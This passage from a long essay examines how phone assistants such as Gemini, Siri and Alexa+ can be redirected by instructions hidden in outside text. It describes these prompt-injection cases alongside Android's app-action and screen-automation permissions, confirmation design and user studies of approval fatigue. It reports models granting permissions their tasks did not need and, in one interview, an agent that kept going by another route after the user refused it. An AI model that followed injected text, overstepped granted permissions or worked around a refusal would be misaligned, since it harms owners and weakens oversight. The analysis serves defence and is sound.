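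The shortage of tests makes comparisons between the companies unreliable. Google has the longest public record of successful attacks partly because researchers have studied Gemini most, and those studies led to fixes. No comparable studies show whether Siri AI or Alexa+ would have done better.

### Whose permission is missing

It is natural to call all of these attacks confused deputy problems, but the formal definition doesn't quite fit a phone. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write R for the set of permitted pairs, so that (user, calendar) ∈ R means that the user may access the calendar. In their definition, an agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and:

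(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

The agent has a permission that the user who gave the command lacks. One example is an employee who asks an office assistant for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the assistant can, and it provides the salaries. Hardy's compiler also fits this pattern, because the user who named the billing file had no permission to write to it.

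On a phone, the owner may open their own windows and send messages from their own number. The person without permission is the author of the outside text:

(author, target) ∉ R, (user, target) ∈ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

The office assistant should act with the employee's permissions instead of its own, so that the request for salaries fails. The same limit would not protect a phone assistant, because the phone's owner is allowed to do everything the attacker wants done.

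Siu and colleagues' separate definition of indirect prompt injection suits the phone better. An action meets it if at least one instruction that led to the action came from a source the system hasn't authenticated, and the action doesn't serve the user's objective. They write the second condition as Hₐ = 0, where Hₐ is 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it doesn't.

An instruction is an attack only if its source is unauthenticated and following it doesn't serve the user's objective. If a user asks Gemini about their meetings and a stranger's invitation causes it to open a window, both conditions are met. A recipe on a website is also unauthenticated, but if the user asked the assistant to follow it, setting the oven to the stated temperature serves the user's objective. A rule against following any instructions in outside text would block the recipe as well as the attack.

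A phone can't simply compute either part of the definition, because it would have to determine which words in the context caused the model to act and what the user really wanted. Siu and colleagues call the functions that supply these answers oracles, and present them as ideals that real defences can only approximate.

The definition also works better for action poisoning than for data poisoning. Siu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to order the ingredients for dinner. The recipe's web page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Paying is part of the task, so the action serves the user's objective, but the instruction on the page determines which of the user's cards is charged. The researchers call this a security violation. But their combined formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the objective,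 so it would seem to allow the payment.

An attacker could also leave out the instruction altogether. Suppose an email that appears to come from a restaurant gives a false telephone number, and the user asks the assistant to ring the restaurant about tonight's booking. The assistant finds the email and calls the number. A classifier that looks for malicious instructions wouldn't flag the email, because it contains none, and the user did request a call. To catch the mistake, the assistant would have to check the number against a source the sender doesn't control.

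## How apps let the assistant act inside them

Gemini could stream video of a victim by opening a Zoom link, because Zoom already had permission to use the camera. Assistants now have two better ways to use other apps than opening links.

An app's developer can declare an app action, a function such as "create a note", for the assistant to call. The assistant can also use screen automation, operating the app's ordinary buttons and text boxes as a person would. Either way, the app does the work with its own permissions, so the assistant can get results that its own permissions would not allow.

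### From a declared function to a call

Android's version of app actions is AppFunctions. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares them to the tools in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, except that AppFunctions run on the phone rather than on a server.

To let assistants add notes to a note-taking app, its developer marks the function that creates a note and describes in plain English what it does and what its inputs mean. Google's software library turns this into a file listing the app's functions, and Android adds the list to a searchable index on the phone. An assistant can search the index for functions that suit a request. If the user says "Remind me to pick up my package at work today at 5 PM", the model might choose a function for creating tasks and fill in the title, time and place.

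The assistant must go through Android to run the function, sending a request that names the app, the function and the inputs. According to the blogger utzcoz, who analysed Android's source code, Android then checks that the request comes from the app identified as its sender, that any employer policy on the phone allows it, that the sender may use the target app's functions, and that the function is switched on. Android then starts the target app's service, which runs the function and returns a result.

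The developer writes the description of a function and the model reads it before choosing, so the description is itself outside text. A misleading description could attract requests meant for another app, as a similar-sounding name did with Alexa skills. The risk is small while Google admits only a few apps, but it would grow if any developer could take part.

Narrow functions don't prevent an ordinary indirect prompt injection either. In one of Google's examples, a user asks the assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. Any instructions in her email are already in the model's context when it chooses the second function.

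### Who may call other apps' functions

Calling a function in another app requires a permission named EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. Google has changed the rules for it several times.

Fahrezi's *Add AppFunctions related permissions*, the code that introduced the permission to call app functions, at first limited it to a preinstalled app in the assistant role. A second permission, for "trusted" callers, went to the system component that supplies Android's own intelligent features. Android Authority reported during the development of Android 16 that an app could refuse calls from the assistant and accept only those from trusted callers.

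Google then dropped the link to the assistant role. The new wording, in Adesina's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission*, gave the permission to privileged system apps in general. Google also removed the trusted permission, so apps could no longer use it to separate the assistant from the rest of the system. *Merge "Remove EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_TRUSTED" into main*, e Foundation's copy of the code change, confirms the removal.

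In a further change, *Merge "Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission" into main*, Liao reclassified the permission as "normal", the class that Android grants automatically at installation. Holding the permission is no longer enough, because the caller must also be on the device's allowlist, and the user can approve or disapprove its access. Whoever controls the list now decides which assistants can take part. Most of the list comes from a setting that can change without a new version of Android, according to utzcoz, and each entry gives an app's name and signing certificate. Choosing a different default assistant therefore doesn't necessarily give it access to functions in other apps.

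The user's approval applies to a pair of apps, such as Gemini and a note-taking app. Android can store an explicit yes or no from the user, which overrides decisions from most other sources. It can also store a "pregrant", which comes with the phone and counts as a yes until someone refuses.

Android 17 has made this choice more visible, but it isn't yet the norm. Google's *AppFunctionManager* describes a property that an app uses to declare that it supports user control over these calls. Google added the property in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface, which is in an August list of changes, Google's *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026). If an app hasn't declared this support, Android gives the caller "always allow" access by default, and the owner has to restrict or block it in the settings. Google intends to ignore the property in a future release but doesn't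 explain which behaviour will then apply to everyone.

Although this permission is only about two years old, it can work much like an inherited one, because the access may be in place before the owner has thought about it.

Few people can use the whole system yet. In May 2026, Google still described the connection between AppFunctions and Gemini as a private preview, with a limited number of apps and assistants. But some functions had already reached ordinary users. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026) reported in February that Gemini could use them in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers.

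### What the app knows about its caller

On Android 16, an app that received a call could see the caller's name and signing certificate, so it could, for instance, accept calls from Gemini and reject all others. Google strongly advised developers not to do this. From Android 17 they can't, because the name is always blank and the certificate unknown, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*.

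Google's reason is that a function should behave the same way for every caller. This helps smaller assistants, because a popular app can't use the caller's name to serve Gemini and refuse them. But a bank might have good reasons to tell one company's assistant a customer's balance and not another's, and it now has to rely on Android's allowlist and the customer's settings for that. The bank can still reject inputs that make no sense, switch the function off for all callers, or never declare it.

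The caller's name would not have exposed an indirect prompt injection anyway, because Gemini makes the call whether the instruction comes from the user or from injected text. In the code that utzcoz examined, the assistant can also label each request as a response to a user's query, a scheduled task or something else. But no label covers instructions from somebody else's text, so a call prompted by a stranger's invitation would probably still be labelled as a response to a user's query.

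### How an app action becomes a tool for Siri

On Apple devices, app actions are called App Intents, and developers connect them to Siri's model through schemas. A schema is Apple's template for a common kind of action, such as deleting photos or setting a timer, and includes the details the action needs.

Apple demonstrates this with an imaginary social network for tea drinkers. Its developer has written an App Intent for deleting a photo from the user's feed. When the developer adopts the matching schema, "deleteAssets", the action becomes a tool that Siri's model can call. The model then decides when to call it and which photo to pass.

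On Android, the developer's own description can be the main guide to what a function does, though Android also has predefined schemas. Apple's approach gives the system more information. Siri's software can treat anything that adopts the "deleteAssets" schema as destructive, whatever the developer named it, and the schema includes Apple's own risk rating and lock screen rule. However, a developer with an unusual feature may find no schema that fits.

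### Photos that Gemini has no permission to see

In the first well-known use of AppFunctions, one app benefits from another app's permission. The owner of a Samsung Galaxy S26 can tell Gemini, "Show me pictures of my cat from Samsung Gallery." Gemini finds and calls the Gallery app's search function, and the photos appear in the conversation.

The request could still work even if the owner has never let the Google app, which holds Gemini's permissions, see the photos on the phone. Gallery opens the photos with its own permission, and Android checks only whether Gemini may call Gallery's functions. An owner who sees that the Google app's photo permission is off could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Gemini can't get at any pictures.

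This is the permission re-delegation that Felt and colleagues found in Android apps in 2011, except that the developers now intend it and the owner asked for it. The problem is that the photos then stay available in the conversation. McCullough gives the example of texting them to friends, which the model could do by mistake as well as at the owner's request.

Android has a fairly precise way for apps to share files with the assistant. A function can return a file's address along with temporary permission for the caller to open it. If the file is a picture, the assistant can open that picture but not the rest of the library, which is close to Hardy's idea of a capability. The permission doesn't limit what the assistant does with the picture after opening it.

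### Operating an app through its screen

Most apps have not declared any functions for assistants. For these, Android has a framework named Computer Control, which Gemini uses for screen automation.

When someone asks Gemini to book a ride to the airport, Android opens the ride app on a virtual display, an extra screen that exists only in software, so the owner can keep using the real one. Gemini takes a screenshot, and a model works out from it where to tap, swipe or type. Android carries out the action through a virtual touchscreen and keyboard, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. In the code that utzcoz analysed, the system waits two to three seconds after each action for the screen to settle, so this is much slower than calling a function.

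Only an assistant that the manufacturer preloaded can use the framework, according to Google's *Android Computer Control*. The assistant needs a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, and must name the apps it will operate in a session, up to six. Android shows the owner a dialog before the first use. 9to5Google found the corresponding setting in a test version of Android 16, on the same "special app access" page as notification access. The Google app was the only one listed. The default was "Ask every time", and the other choices were to always or never allow it.

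The ride app runs as usual, with the owner's account, saved addresses and permissions. If the owner has denied location access to the Google app but allowed it for the ride app, the pickup point still appears on the map, and Gemini can read it from the screenshot.

The feature began in March 2026 with six apps, including Uber, DoorDash and Starbucks, on the Galaxy S26 and later the Pixel 10. It was available in the United States and, on the Samsung phones, in South Korea. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that Google opened the beta in November to adults in the United Kingdom, India and Japan with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26.

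Google's servers send every phone with Android 17 a full list of the apps in which Gemini can automate tasks. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 apps on the regular version of the list on 12 November, up from 106 two days earlier. Another 20 appeared only on an experimental version of Android. Google had by then mentioned "more than 40" apps without publishing the full list. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a modified copy of Uber doesn't qualify.

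Besides takeaway and taxi apps, the list includes Outlook, Teams and Slack, which are full of text from other people. Siddiqui found that some of the listed work apps, such as Word and Outlook, did not yet support automation. In India, the list includes the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order from a restaurant on Zomato, it got past an unrelated screen about dark mode, found the dish, chose the right portion and added a free dessert. It then stopped and left the payment to him.

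### Who watches, and who can refuse

Owners can watch Gemini's progress live, take over, or stop the task. If they switch to something else, a notification they can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen, according to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*. Gemini is also supposed to hand over control for steps such as entering a password or finalising a payment.

Google nevertheless puts much of the burden on the owner. Its help page, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, calls monitoring the most important protection and holds users responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. It warns that text inside an app could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation or change the delivery address. But the feature's main attraction is that it works in the background, and few people will watch Gemini while it places an order.

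The app's developer has no comparable say. Google's guide says developers don't need to change anything for an assistant to operate their app, and it describes no way to opt out. Android already lets an app keep its window out of the screenshots an assistant ordinarily receives, but the guide doesn't mention whether this also works on the virtual display. In practice, the assistant can't operate an app if Google leaves it off the list or the device's owner refuses.

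Earlier in 2026, Google promised to add switches for individual apps by the end of the year, which would give owners finer control. For now, turning screen automation off doesn't stop Gemini from using Connected Apps, which have their own settings. Gemini uses a Connected App instead of the screen whenever one can do the job.

### Comparing the two routes

| | AppFunctions | Computer Control |
|---|---|---|
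| Has the app's developer agreed? | Yes, by declaring each function | Not necessarily; Google chooses the apps |
| Has the owner agreed? | Possibly only by default, for each pair of assistant and app | Yes, in a dialog, for one session or permanently |
| What can the assistant do? | Call the declared functions | Use whatever buttons the app's screens contain, within Gemini's own limits |
| What can it see? | The results that the functions return | Everything the app displays |
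| What record remains? | An entry for each call, kept for seven days | A live view during the task; utzcoz lists no comparable history |

AppFunctions are a better way to grant access than screen automation in most respects. A developer who declares a function for listing notes hasn't agreed to let an assistant change the account's password, whereas screen automation could in principle reach any page of the app. The assistant also receives less irrelevant text. A function that returns a taxi fare need not return the advertisement next to it, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

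Still, the owner grants permission for a pair of apps rather than for each function, so allowing Gemini to read notes also allows it to create and edit them, unless the developer has switched those functions off.

Android's record of these calls is also incomplete. According to utzcoz, it logs the assistant, the app, the time and duration of the call, the assistant's label for the request and a link to the conversation, but not which function ran or with what inputs. After an unwanted change, an owner with access to the log could see that Gemini used the notes app for two seconds on Tuesday morning, but would need the conversation to find out what it did. Google has also promised to show in Android's Privacy Dashboard which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used.

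Screen automation is easier to monitor than a function call, which happens out of sight and may finish in an instant. An owner who watches Gemini tap through a ride app can notice the wrong destination and intervene. The choice between the two routes is therefore partly between limiting an assistant in advance and being able to catch its mistakes as they happen.

### When an agent meets a permission dialog

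An assistant that works through the screen sometimes encounters a permission dialog meant for the phone's owner. For example, a user asks it to set an alarm, and the clock app requests microphone access. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how language models respond to such dialogs when no attacker is involved.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite on 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps, such as creating a calendar event or playing a song. At the third step of each task, an imitation Android permission dialog appeared. Each model did every task four times, with a different permission request each time, for a total of 1,072 trials.

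The clock app made four permission requests, but the alarm needed only the one for notifications, without which it might not alert anyone. The other three were for features the task didn't require: using the phone's location to update the time zone, the contacts to share alarms with friends, and the microphone to let the user stop an alarm by voice. The researchers expected a careful agent to accept the notification request and to refuse the other three or leave them to the user.

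They then repeated the tests with two additions to the models' instructions. One was a short reminder to consider whether the task required the permission. The other was a four-step procedure that ended with refusing anything not strictly necessary.

| Model | Needed permissions accepted: no guidance / reminder / procedure | Unneeded permissions accepted: no guidance / reminder / procedure |
|---|---|---|
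| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 94.0% / 31.8% | 69.2% / 22.7% / 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% / 92.6% / 52.9% | 56.1% / 18.2% / 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% / 68.2% / 27.9% | 26.8% / 15.7% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% / 34.9% / 16.2% | 25.6% / 2.6% / 0% |

Without guidance, every model accepted at least a quarter of the permissions it didn't need. Gemini accepted every request in the calendar app, including the one for the microphone. GPT-5 refused all of the most sensitive requests in four of the five apps, but it gave the clock app microphone access in 36% of trials.

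Better instructions helped, but mostly by making the models refuse more permissions, including needed ones. The reminder worked well for Gemini, which still accepted nearly all the permissions it needed. With the stricter procedure, the models almost never accepted an unneeded permission, but they also refused roughly half to five sixths of the needed ones, so an owner's alarm, for example, might never go off.

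Giving Gemini worked examples seemed to solve the problem in one small test, where it accepted all eight needed permissions and none of the eight unneeded ones. However, one of the examples was a calendar app asking to send event reminders, the same permission that was needed in the test. With a separate "verifier" prompt, which had models judge only the permission, no model approved more than two of the eight needed requests.

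### What the models went by

Two further experiments looked at why the models accepted so many requests. In the first, the models were working in the calendar and saw dialogs that differed only in the name of the app making the request. They accepted 26 of 32 requests from the calendar and none of 32 from a music app. During a music task, they accepted requests from the calendar no more often than from the music app, so they weren't simply trusting apps that come with the phone.

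In the second, the dialog stayed the same and the task changed. The calendar app asked for the owner's contacts to share playlists, which makes no sense for a calendar. The models accepted this in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. They seem to have treated a request from the app they were already using as part of the task, and to have given little weight to the stated reason.

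Some models also wrote out their reasoning. In one example, Gemini wrote that it couldn't see why adding a note to a homework event would require access to contacts, but concluded that it had to tap "Allow" to proceed, although "Don't allow" would also have closed the dialog. The researchers treat these passages only as illustrations, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision.

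The percentages depend on a fairly strict view of what an agent may accept. Some owners, for example, would be happy for their calendar to show birthdays from the contact list. Three independent experts mostly agreed with the researchers' labels, but disputed whether looking up a contact requires permission to make calls. GPT-5 usually refused that request, which accounts for some of its low score on needed permissions. The agents also could not ask the owner a question and then continue, so a cautious model had to refuse or give up on the task.

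The dialogs were imitations in a single test system, so no app gained a permission. The study is good evidence that these models could not be relied on to answer permission dialogs on the owner's behalf, though newer models may do better. It doesn't measure how often commercial phone assistants make the same mistake.

### New permissions without the owner

If an agent taps "Allow" on a real permission dialog, it gives another app a new permission, whereas inheritance adds none to the phone. For example, if an agent setting an alarm lets a clock app use the microphone, the app keeps that access after the alarm is set, until the owner revokes it or stops using the app for months.

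The two problems can make each other worse. An assistant that accepts a travel app's location request can then read the location from the app's screen or receive it from one of the app's functions, even if the owner has refused to give the assistant that information directly. The owner also loses the main benefit of Android's runtime prompts if the assistant answers them.

Gemini can't answer Android's permission dialogs through Computer Control, at least in the code that utzcoz examined. The framework always blocks PermissionController, the system component that displays these dialogs, from the virtual display. In the Android 17 source code, Google also applies touch filtering to the dialog that lets an assistant use Computer Control. This defends against apps that try to trick the owner into tapping something hidden.

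The block is a blunt way to do what the researchers recommend: separate doing a task from approving permissions. They imagine a more flexible system that would approve well-tested, low-risk requests automatically and pass the rest to the owner, but they haven't built or tested one. Android's rule doesn't rely on the model's judgement, so the high acceptance rates in the study don't apply to Gemini's screen automation. But the rule covers only Computer Control, so it wouldn't protect someone who runs an agent on their phone by other means, as the researchers did.

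It also covers only the dialogs that Android displays. Apps have many consent screens of their own, for example to accept new terms, receive marketing or let a company share data with its partners. Android treats these as ordinary parts of an app, and Gemini can presumably tap their buttons like any others. Google's examples of when Gemini may hand over control include signing in and creating an account, but not agreeing to a privacy policy. If Gemini taps "Agree" while ordering a pizza, the delivery company may gain new rights over the owner's data even though no permission on the phone changes.

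## Confirmation requests and lock screen limits

Apple and Google both expect their models to choose a wrong action sometimes, so they place checks between the model's choice and the action. The assistant can ask the user to confirm an action before running it, and it can refuse some requests until someone unlocks the phone.

### How Apple decides when to ask

When Siri's model picks an app action, Apple's software first passes the choice to a component called Risk Evaluation. Every schema, Apple's template for a common kind of action, lists the side effects such an action can have. Risk Evaluation combines this list with the current state of the device. If the resulting risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm, and if the user declines, the app's code never starts.

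Apple rates actions as riskier if they destroy data, send it out, or change content that several people share. If an owner asks for a summary of the week's meetings, one of the invitations might contain an instruction to delete photos. Because deletion destroys data, Siri will probably ask the owner to confirm it first, even if the model follows the instruction. An owner who wanted only a summary has an obvious reason to refuse.

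Setting a timer is a harder case. It destroys nothing, but an attacker can use the timer's label to pass instructions to a later conversation. Google says Gemini can also rename and list timers, so the same trick might work on Gemini.

No fixed rule for confirmation suits the timer. If Siri always asked, people would have to approve every timer they set while cooking, but if it never asked, attackers could still exploit the label. Apple therefore makes confirmation depend on the state of the device. It doesn't explain what that state includes, but whether the model has just read outside text may well matter. A timer that the model sets after reading a stranger's email deserves more suspicion than one that someone requests at the start of a conversation, when a stranger has had little opportunity to interfere.

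Developers can add confirmations of their own, as an Apple reply on its developer forum explains in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

### Why Apple starts with deterministic checks

Apple advises developers to start with deterministic checks, which follow the same rule every time, because they are easier to audit and reason about. It recommends then adding probabilistic checks, which work only some of the time.

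In Apple's sample code for an app with its own agent, a function runs whenever the model calls a tool, before the tool does anything. If the tool would order tea, the function asks the user to confirm, and a refusal stops the order. An attacker's text may change which tool the model calls, but it can't make the software skip this function.

Another function uses spotlighting to mark posts from a public feed as untrusted. The software adds the markers reliably, but they help only if the model follows them. Apple still recommends them because some models may follow them better than others. Apple also suggests replacing personal details with a placeholder before the model reads them, so that the model can't leak them.

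A confirmation is deterministic only until the question appears. After that, the result depends on a person, who may be tired, busy or unable to tell what is wrong.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) also describes a mixture of defenses: classifiers, link checks, confirmations, and reminders to the model to stick to the user's task. The classifiers and reminders are probabilistic. In a later post, Google says indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

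### What Google asks about

In one of Google's examples, a user tells Gemini to delete everything on Saturday's calendar. Gemini finds three events, displays their details, and asks before deleting them. This is a fairly good confirmation because the user can see exactly what will be deleted.

For screen automation, Google says Gemini "aims to ask" before actions such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* gives a broader list of actions to confirm for Gemini Agent, an experimental feature for longer tasks: sending communications, modifying the user's data, making purchases, submitting web forms and scheduling events. Users can approve each task separately or tap "Confirm all", which saves time but combines several decisions into one. Google also advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because a user who is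 offline may not be able to stop a mistake.

Google has said that users will have to confirm anything Gemini buys for them, according to Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*. But Google's help page for screen automation lists completing a purchase without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes. Google may mean that Gemini is designed to ask for confirmation but can fail to do so.

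If so, some of these confirmations probably depend on the model recognising that it is about to buy something. The software can look up what kind of action it is when an assistant calls an app action, but when the assistant works through the screen, the software receives a tap at a position, and the button there could be "Back" or "Place order".

### Access on a locked phone

A confirmation does little to stop someone who has picked up the owner's phone, because that person can approve the request. Apple therefore gives app actions an authentication policy, which determines whether they can run while the device is locked. Each schema has a default policy based on the sensitivity of the action and its data. Developers can make the policy stricter, but if they try to weaken it, the build fails and Apple's tools show the least strict policy allowed. Actions without a schema have no such minimum,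 so their safety depends more on the developer.

On a locked Android phone, Gemini can set timers, play music, create calendar events and notes, and control most smart home devices, according to Google. It makes calls and sends texts only if the owner has opted in, and it asks for an unlock before handling personal content, such as reading the calendar. Google also says the owner must turn on both the call and message setting and Android's own setting for sensitive notifications before Gemini can read and answer notifications on the lock screen.

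The old Assistant had somewhat different limits. According to Google, users had to unlock the device before it could use Google Photos or open another app, but it could show personal results on the lock screen if it recognised the owner's voice. Someone who opened it with a gesture could get those results without a voice check.

These limits mainly protect against a person holding the phone. They only partly restrict what outside text can do. If Gemini reads a malicious notification aloud on a locked phone, the text might still get it to change the thermostat, because that action doesn't require an unlock. The lock can also fail. A flaw reported in July 2026 let Gemini send text messages without the PIN.

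### Alexa+ in a shared home

Amazon offers a setting for some headphones and glasses that blocks personal responses while the owner's phone is locked. It covers contacts, shopping, location, the Amazon account and smart home devices. But according to Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa*, the setting "isn't available with Alexa+", so someone who relies on it loses that restriction by upgrading.

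A kitchen speaker has no lock screen, so Amazon attaches checks to particular actions. Alexa requires a spoken code to unlock a compatible door lock, according to Ring, Amazon's home security company. Locking the door needs no code, which makes sense because a mistake there does less harm.

Owners can require a four-digit code for purchases, as described in Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*. They can also restrict orders to recognised voices, but this limit does not cover Kindle books, skills and several other digital purchases, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Adults invited by the owner to share the account can manage voice purchasing themselves, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*.

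Private information is more exposed. Anyone in the room can ask Alexa+ for the order history, as a parent recounts in *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* (Tom's Guide). Voice profiles can restrict some of this access. Echo Show screens can also recognise faces, but Amazon's *What Is Visual ID on Echo Show?* describes this as an optional way to bring up the right person's calendar, not as a lock.

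When Alexa+ books a table or orders a ride, the customer gets an email from the service provider, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. This email is also called a confirmation, but it arrives after the booking, so it can help the customer notice a mistake but can't prevent one.

A spoken code is a much stronger check than a spoken "yes". In the 2022 attack that made an Echo command itself, the researchers added a "yes" to their recording, but they couldn't have added a code they didn't know. A code should also stop an instruction hidden in an email, if software outside the model checks the code and the owner doesn't say it out of habit.

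### What the user can see

A confirmation request usually shows only the next step, which may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and copies complete invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user chose the auditor and expects a report, and the request doesn't show the note or the file's contents.

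If an attacker replaces Mum's number with their own, a confirmation that displays the number gives the owner a chance to notice, while one that shows only "Mum" might not. An attack is harder to spot when outside text gets the model to include something private in a message to the right person, because the owner has to read the message and realise that the detail doesn't belong there.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a confirmation on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions.

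| What the confirmation showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
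| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the combined statement told people that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from the statement could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the statement and 7 of 30 with the log.

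To produce the statement, the system has to record where data came from. If an agent makes a new file z′ from sources z₁ to zₖ, the record keeps the ancestry L of every source:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The symbol ⊇ means that the file's ancestry includes at least everything on the right. On a phone, a message the model wrote after reading a stranger's email would still have that email in its ancestry, even if the model had reworded everything. In a separate test without participants, the researchers' monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations, so it would sometimes have failed to warn the user. Apple and Google don't mention showing the outside text that influenced an action when they describe their confirmations.

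### How attention falls with repetition

Researchers knew well before language models that people often approve requests without reading them. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and others, which found that few people paid attention to or understood Android's installation permissions. They also cite Böhme and Köpsell, who found in 2010 that people tended to accept consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. But design affects how people respond, as Akhawe and Felt showed for security warnings in 2013.

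With agents, the problem is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic measured it with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, its programming agent. In each session, the testing company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

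Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but points out that the automatic check missed 11%, and wants more independent evidence.

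Similar problems appear in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 105, including some of those 80.

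In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. This is a closer comparison for phone assistants, since few people will see 50 confirmations in a row from one. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the seven unrequested actions. About a third let the assistant read their private messages, and a similar share let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

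These actions weren't attacks, and not every approval was a mistake. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport about their flight, for example, even though they hadn't asked it to. So the 40% measures how readily people accept extra actions, rather than how often they would fall for an attack.

Yan let another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond what they had requested. Participants reported feeling in control whichever system they used. That feeling may be unreliable, since *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, found that users often don't notice when they have stopped checking an agent's work.

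### Whether rarer requests work better

Defenders of confirmations can reply that these studies test the wrong design. If an assistant asks only about risky actions, people may take its questions seriously. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that risk-based screening was the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but found no product using it. The survey appeared in May, and Apple presented its own risk-based system in June.

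Some of Anthropic's data supports the reply. Claude Code users approve 97% of ordinary permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do examine some of what they are asked. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject it because they want a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

Yan's study tested this more directly, with less encouraging results. For a third group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the request. This group allowed those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the study can't show how well rarer requests would work over months. But it suggests that reducing the number of requests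 isn't enough if people can't see why an action is a problem. Anthropic's testers also missed most of the dangerous commands early on, before much fatigue could build up.

How a warning is presented somewhat affects whether people notice an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. People noticed something odd 8.6% of the time with a single notice at the start, 20% with a constant reminder, and 25% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output. Interruptions are therefore worth having, but people still missed three quarters of the attacks.

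*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone. An assistant could then ask for confirmation only before actions the user can't reliably take back, such as sending a message. But refusing one action may not stop the model from trying to get the same result another way. One interviewee in the study said that after they refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and they couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

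Google's main alternative for screen automation is to have the owner watch. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers some support for this. People supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Approving by voice

The experiments by Hossain, Li, Yan and Anthropic all used screens, but many people use a device assistant because they can't look at a screen. Apple recommends using Siri from the lock screen when the user's hands are occupied, and Amazon promotes Alexa+ for writing and sending emails "all by voice".

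A driver can listen to the recipient's name and a short message, but probably not to an account of which emails and web pages influenced the message. Hossain's volunteers typically spent more than half a minute reading the most informative confirmations, and a listener can't glance back at a detail. A short description of the action would be easiest for a driver to follow, but people given that version approved 55% of unsafe requests.

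An assistant could postpone risky actions until the user can look at the screen. That would be reasonable for someone in a car, but it would block those actions for blind people and others who depend on speech. For them, a spoken code might be a better compromise, though it would confirm the speaker's identity without showing that they understood the action.

### What the companies have not published

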